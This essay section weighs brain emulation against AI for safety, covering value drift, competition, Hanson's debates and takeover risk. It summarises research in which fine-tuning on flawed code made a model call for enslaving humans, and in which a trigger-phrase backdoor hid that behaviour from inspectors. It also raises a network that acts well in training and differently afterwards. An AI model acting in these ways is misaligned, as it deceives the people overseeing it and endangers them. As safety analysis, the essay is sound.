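If some of the people scanned turned out to be dangerous, the others could restrain them. Suppose 1 per cent of people would abuse great power, and a project emulates 1,000 people chosen at random. It should expect about ten abusers, and the chance of more than 30 is less than one in a million. But this protection lasts only while the 1,000 people have similar numbers of copies. If those numbers diverge, a tiny minority could come to dominate, as the five lawyers who took over their trade did.

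A disaster caused by emulations could involve more suffering than one caused by an AI with goals unrelated to people, because some humans enjoy cruelty and emulations could inherit this trait. Such an AI might kill everyone, but it would have no particular goal of hurting them.

### Four thousand years of extra time

The speed of emulations could give careful researchers more time. Salamon and Shulman point out that the United States was four years ahead of any rival in building the atomic bomb. If a project with a four-year lead could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design a safe AI. This assumes plenty of hardware, and the speed helps only with work that people can do by thinking or running software. Laboratory experiments would take as long as before, which would seem 1,000 times longer to the researchers.

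The researchers' values could also drift during the extra time. Four thousand years is 160 human generations. If the researchers' culture changed as much per generation as Dutch values did, in a random direction each time, it would typically end up 3 to 5 standard deviations from where it began. Restarting the researchers from saved states would limit the drift. A project that needed only fifty extra years would be in much less danger of drifting, and could finish in 18 days.

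Emulations might also find AI research less hurried. Salamon and Shulman cite a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. One reason is that computers keep getting faster while people don't. But an emulated researcher speeds up along with her computer. A test of a new AI that takes a day of her time now will still take about a day of her time when both run on chips ten times as fast. This helps her keep track of the experiment, though it doesn't stop rivals from buying more chips or inventing better software.

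Supporters of emulation can also name a safeguard for each of the main ways it might go wrong.

| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The scanned person has bad values | Choose the person carefully | Power may change someone who behaved well without it |
| The emulation is inaccurate | Test it at human speed or slower | Some faults take months to appear |
| Values change over years lived | Return to a saved state | The emulation loses what it has learned |
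| Competition favours other values | Let one group take control and end the competition | Everything depends on that group |
| Edits change values | Study editing thoroughly before using it | One impatient group can ignore the delay |

Supporters argue that these dangers are at least foreseeable, whereas a mistake in designing an AI might rest on an assumption nobody noticed. That seems right for the first three dangers, which a single careful laboratory could manage. But the last two safeguards require one group to get far enough ahead to control everyone else, and technologies such as genome sequencing spread quickly to many laboratories. A secret government project might keep its lead for longer, but it would then hold the power that Shulman warned could produce a permanent dictatorship.

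### Facing AI afterwards

Salamon and Shulman don't regard a world of emulations as stable. If human researchers can design a powerful AI, emulated researchers can do it faster, and competition may erode their values in the meantime. The outcomes they consider stable are extinction, totalitarianism and an explosion of machine intelligence, controlled or uncontrolled. They still think passing through emulation would "probably" improve the odds.

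*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's analysis, in which emulation would turn one dangerous transition into two, first to emulations and then to AI. The second should be less explosive because the people managing it would already be fast and numerous. If they were also more intelligent than we are, the gap between them and the AI would be smaller, which should make the AI easier to control. The first group to build emulations might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without pressure from rivals.

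A calculation shows how much the second transition would have to improve. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and the move to emulations carries a 10 per cent risk of its own. The two routes are equally safe if the later move to AI has a risk of about 22 per cent:

1 − (0.90 × 0.78) ≈ 0.30

If the move to emulations carried a 25 per cent risk, the later AI risk would have to fall below 7 per cent for the emulation route to be safer overall. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the move to emulations, taken alone, can be less risky than AI and still raise the total risk.

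*Superintelligence 27* concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk across both transitions is unclear. It responds to each supposed benefit of emulation. We understand how people behave, but have much less idea how modified emulations would. Emulations might inherit human nature, but that may be a poor template. The change might also be slower than a change to AI, but that would leave time for several powers to compete, which is what worries Bostrom most in his writing on evolution. It might not be slower, though, because a nearly finished emulation could be worth very little, so the first working one might come as a shock.

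Value drift weakens the argument for two transitions, which assumes that the people who face the second transition want roughly what we want. By then, most emulations might be repeatedly edited copies of a few hundred people whom employers chose for their output. They could be excellent at controlling an AI and use it for purposes we would hate.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that emulations would stay human for long enough to help. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, told a workshop that keeping up with AI through emulation was like helping horses compete with cars. Tallinn also worried about very capable emulations that weren't quite human. If giving up some of one's humanity brought an advantage, emulations might cause the runaway process that people expect from AI, which would be a faster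 version of the editing ratchet.

### Research that might help AI first

Trying to build emulations could also bring dangerous AI closer. According to Salamon and Shulman, emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the study of how neurons process information. All three would also help people build AI that works like a brain. Salamon was least certain about this part of the argument, and asked which technology extra funding would speed up more.

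A project that fails near the end might do the most harm. Suppose researchers learn how the brain stores concepts and plans ahead, but can't reproduce the hormones and drives that make a person kind. An AI company could use what they had learned without waiting for the rest. The research would then do more harm than good for most of its course, and would be beneficial overall only if somebody finished a faithful emulation. With a 10 per cent chance of finishing, the project would be worth starting only if the benefit of success were more than nine times the harm of stopping part way.

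Researchers could try to avoid this by copying a brain without learning how it works. But they would probably need partial models to test their methods, and a tool that copies a whole brain can also copy a piece of one. Secrecy might help for a while, but many people would have to keep the secret for years.

An AI network trained to fill the gaps in a brain scan might behave like the scanned person for thirty seconds and then gradually diverge, because it learns differently. Each gap filled this way makes the emulation more useful but weakens the reason for trusting it, which was that it worked like a human being.

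Sandberg was less worried. Wiley reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because it could focus on reproducing neurons rather than understanding the algorithms they carry out. This fits Hanson's comparison of emulation to porting software. But if Byrnes is right that nobody can get a brain model working without understanding it, emulation researchers will have to understand those algorithms too.

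The recent history of AI makes both sides' claims less important. Companies built today's language models with little help from brain scans, so emulation research would add to a field that is already far ahead. The possible harm is now smaller than it looked in 2010, so emulations are also less likely to arrive in time to make AI safer. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, still hopes that work on emulation will improve our understanding of human nature enough to help with alignment.

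Salamon and Shulman mention a different order, in which a partly controlled AI helps to build emulations, which then help to build a better AI. This order now looks more likely than emulation without AI. People would have to trust the first AI to reconstruct human minds. An untrustworthy AI could slightly change an emulation's values, and existing fidelity tests might not detect the change.

### Stolen computers and early attacks

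Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, think the risk probably depends on the order in which research advances. They conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. Suppose an emulated lawyer costs $1 million a year to run when emulation first works. She would threaten very few jobs, and governments could watch the price fall. If emulation first worked after computing had become 10,000 times cheaper, she would cost $100 a year from the first day.

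They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. Drawing that population from many different people would also reduce accidental founder selection.

The safety of emulation also depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, and more destabilising if thieves can easily take it. In the lawyers' example, an honest emulation has to earn at least $500 a year to pay for her computer. One who runs on stolen machines doesn't have that expense and could always undercut her. Selection would then favour people who are willing to steal and good at it, instead of people who are content with little.

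A thief could also steal the emulation herself, edit her and sell the version that obeyed. Her original owner's promises about resets and fair treatment wouldn't bind the thief.

Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous otherwise. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software. Openness would prevent one group from monopolising the technology, but it would also remove the long lead that Salamon and Shulman hoped careful researchers might use.

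A lead could also provoke a war. If a country is three months ahead and can run its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they have 250 years of thinking time before its rival catches up. The rival might decide to bomb the computers before the emulations start running.

### Is AI a special case?

Hanson doubts the assumption made so far in this comparison, that AI's values would be worse than those of our other descendants. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that AI isn't likely to destroy much more value than other future scenarios. In the newsletter essay *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases two conversations in which Hanson defended a similar position.

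Hanson points out that ideas about gender, family, work and religion have changed enormously, and he expects them to keep changing even without AI. He also thinks AIs will inherit many of our values, because companies can sell more AIs if the AIs act as though they share those values. Schools and families press children to act on adult values until the children come to hold them, and he sees no reason why this shouldn't work for AI. He expects AIs to continue our arguments and to care about them.

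Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, suggests in one of the conversations that most of the values that have changed were means to an end. A core beneath them, such as enjoying one's experiences, may have changed much less. Human biology may hold that core in place, whereas an AI could want anything. She imagines a world in which a number in a ledger grows and nobody enjoys anything, and is sure it would leave out whatever she cares about.

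Hanson answers that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do. He adds that we don't know which of our own goals are fundamental. Someone may be unable to tell whether she wants profits in order to be liked or wants to be liked in order to make profits. That makes it hard to say what an AI must share with us. But a person can recognise a world that contains nothing she values without knowing exactly what she values.

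If Grace is right about biology, unedited emulations have an advantage over AI, because their software would reproduce the brain processes that keep the core stable. They would lose that advantage if engineers edited those processes. Emulations would also fail her test if they turned out not to be conscious, however human their behaviour.

In the other conversation, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a different view. He thinks an average ancient Greek brought to the present would get over the shock and approve of much that he saw. Mowshowitz himself would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson replies by listing changes our ancestors would probably dislike, such as abandoning their gods, talking back to elders and putting romance before family. Both may be right, since someone can dislike many features of a society and still much prefer it to an empty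 universe.

Grace also asks about delaying change to gain more control over it. Hanson doubts this would make any difference in the long run, and fears that a civilisation that tried to control its descendants would never leave the solar system. But he is considering a future of a billion years, and a pause of a century would take up one ten-millionth of that. His objection therefore matters only if a temporary pause is likely to become permanent.

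### Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

Hanson returned to the argument when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that a mind's training tells us very little about what it will want in new circumstances. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, for example, but they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and that most of what they might want would involve killing us.

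Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that this argument applies to any descendants we have, since selection or training will change them all. If we can't predict what a changed mind will want, and unpredictable wants are usually deadly, we should expect our biological descendants to kill anyone weaker too. He thinks joy and happiness are probably common among possible minds, that training allows some prediction, and that people could keep rewarding and punishing AIs long after building them.

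Some people answer that AI would change faster. Hanson says culture already changes values quickly, and asks why calendar time should matter more than the number of events a mind lives through. One reason is that biological humans, who would be most at risk, need calendar time to notice a change and respond.

Commenters under a repost of Hanson's article debate how well we can predict a mind's behavior from its training. One argues that sucralose and contraception were predictable, because evolution gives animals crude detectors for useful things, and people find new ways to trigger them. Another asks how anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. Their examples suggest that we could often foresee that a mind will misapply its training, but not how. For emulations we already know how, because people have had a long time to discover pursuits such as chess, but we would lose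 that knowledge if we edited the emulations.

Another commenter quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs. Dogs have evolved to be friendly because breeders decide which of them reproduce, and Boudry says people still control which AIs companies develop and release. In this comparison, emulations who own themselves and can pay for their own copies would be like feral dogs from the start, because they would control their own reproduction. An employer who controlled their copying could select for friendliness, as Belyaev did with foxes, but would more probably select for output.

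In an earlier version of his argument, Hanson accused people worried about AI of "othering" it, or fearing it merely because it is different. Carlsmith replied that some differences justify fear, such as a readiness to murder. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into the economy to the claim that the AIs' values will resemble ours. Laws against murder and theft may also stop protecting humans if AIs hold most of the physical power.

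Carlsmith takes Hanson's other claim more seriously. If future humans really would drift until their world seemed worthless to us, even after we had thought about it carefully, that would be a reason to worry about future humans as well, and perhaps to influence their values more, but not to worry less about AI.

Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith says this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that produced them didn't produce somebody else. Creatures that loved suffering would be glad we hadn't interfered with them. He says a better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't fixed our values. He hopes that Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, in which case stopping its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards.

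Hanson still feels uneasy about controlling the values of people who don't exist yet, and thinks the unease should apply to AI too. This seems the most useful point to take from him. If values drift in every kind of descendant, people need a way to judge which changes to accept, and choosing emulations over AI doesn't provide one.

### How long a head start lasts

If the values of emulations and AI both drift, the advantage of starting closer to ours depends on how long the drift continues. Suppose an emulation starts with our values, an AI starts 10 units away, and each round of copying or editing moves either of them 0.5 units in a random direction.

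| Rounds | Typical distance of the emulation | Typical distance of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 51 |

The emulation's advantage is very large for the first ten rounds and has almost disappeared after 10,000. The gap could close much sooner if competition pulled emulations and AIs towards the same profitable values. But if someone stopped the drift early, for example by forming a singleton, the starting point would determine nearly everything. Hanson tends to focus on the late rounds in the table, while people who favour emulation focus on the early ones.

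The disagreement is therefore about how much of their original human character emulations would keep before something stopped the selection and editing. Founder selection alone can make a population strange, but each member is still a person who was born and raised. Even a profession made up of copies of one monarchist would probably love its friends and object to torture. Editing has no such limit, because an engineer can remove the affection and keep the legal skill. So the case for emulations is strongest if they remain hard to edit for a long time, and the research on flies and worms gives some reason to doubt that they will.

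The AI's distance from us is just as uncertain. Companies train language models on human writing and then on human judgements of their answers, so these models don't start with random values. It is hard to tell from their answers whether they have anything like our values or only behave as though they do. If Hanson is right that the resemblance is real, the AI might start 2 units away in the table instead of 10. After 100 rounds it would typically be 5.4 units from us, compared with 5 for the emulation.

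### What happens when engineers edit an AI

AI models already have some of the properties that make emulations worrying. The owners of AI models copy them at almost no cost, run many at once, restart them from saved files and edit them for particular jobs. A common edit is fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model a little further on examples of what they want.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every example answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the edited model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the edited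 model's rate was about 6 per cent.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a security class. The flaws alone therefore can't have caused it. It seems to have mattered that the examples showed an assistant quietly harming the person it was helping. In another version, the code was flawed only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so an inspector who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

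The effect varied between models, and even the edited GPT-4o answered normally most of the time. But when the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to largely restore normal behaviour.

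These experiments support one premise of the editing ratchet, that a narrow change can alter behaviour in situations the engineers weren't thinking about. As with the Parkinson's drugs, testing only the intended skill would have missed the change. The experiments also give reason to doubt that an AI will keep humanlike values just because it started with humanlike behaviour.

However, these fine-tuning experiments on language models are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a brain. Fine-tuning adjusts numbers throughout a network until its answers match the examples. An edit to an emulation might change one type of receptor and leave most of the person's habits and memories alone. Language models have also learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, so a little training may be enough to bring out a different one. Most adults don't have a villainous character that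 could be brought out so easily. The researchers also chose harmful examples on purpose, whereas an employer would want edits that pleased customers.

Edits to an emulation may also be harder to undo than changes to an AI model. A company can retrain an AI model overnight, and today's models rarely have the means to stop it. An edited emulation with money, friends and legal rights might refuse to be changed back.

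### Training an AI to imitate one person

Engineers might get some of the benefits of emulation without scanning a brain, by training an AI to imitate one person. They would record what she does in many situations and train a network to predict her actions. They would aim to align the AI with her alone, which avoids having to define "human values". If the imitation were good enough, it should have roughly her values, and she could run it faster than her own brain to work on AI safety.

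Training a network to predict a person's answers could be dangerous. The person only has to give one answer to a question, but the network has to estimate how likely each possible answer is. That is harder, and a network that became good at it might be more intelligent than the person and have aims of its own. It could behave like the person throughout training and do something else afterwards.

One proposed remedy is to make the prediction easier at first by giving the network recordings of her brain activity from just before she acts, so that it needn't be more capable than she is to predict her actions correctly. The engineers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to reproduce more of her thinking. They would also start with a new network instead of one already trained on most of the internet, so that it wouldn't begin with abilities she lacks. Nobody has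 shown that this would work, and the imitation could go wrong in situations the recordings didn't cover.

It would probably also need far more computing than an ordinary AI of the same ability. A careful company that used it would face the same pressure as the lawyer who checks every edit, because its rivals would sell something cheaper.

Even a perfect imitation would start to drift from its original as soon as it ran. Supporters reply that people usually endorse the way their values change, and that few would harm the person they were ten years ago. This is somewhat reassuring about a decade or two of drift, but at 1,000 times human speed, an imitation would live through 19 years every week. The company could retrain it on the original person each weekend, but it might regard her corrections much as a woman of 60 would regard instructions from herself at 41.
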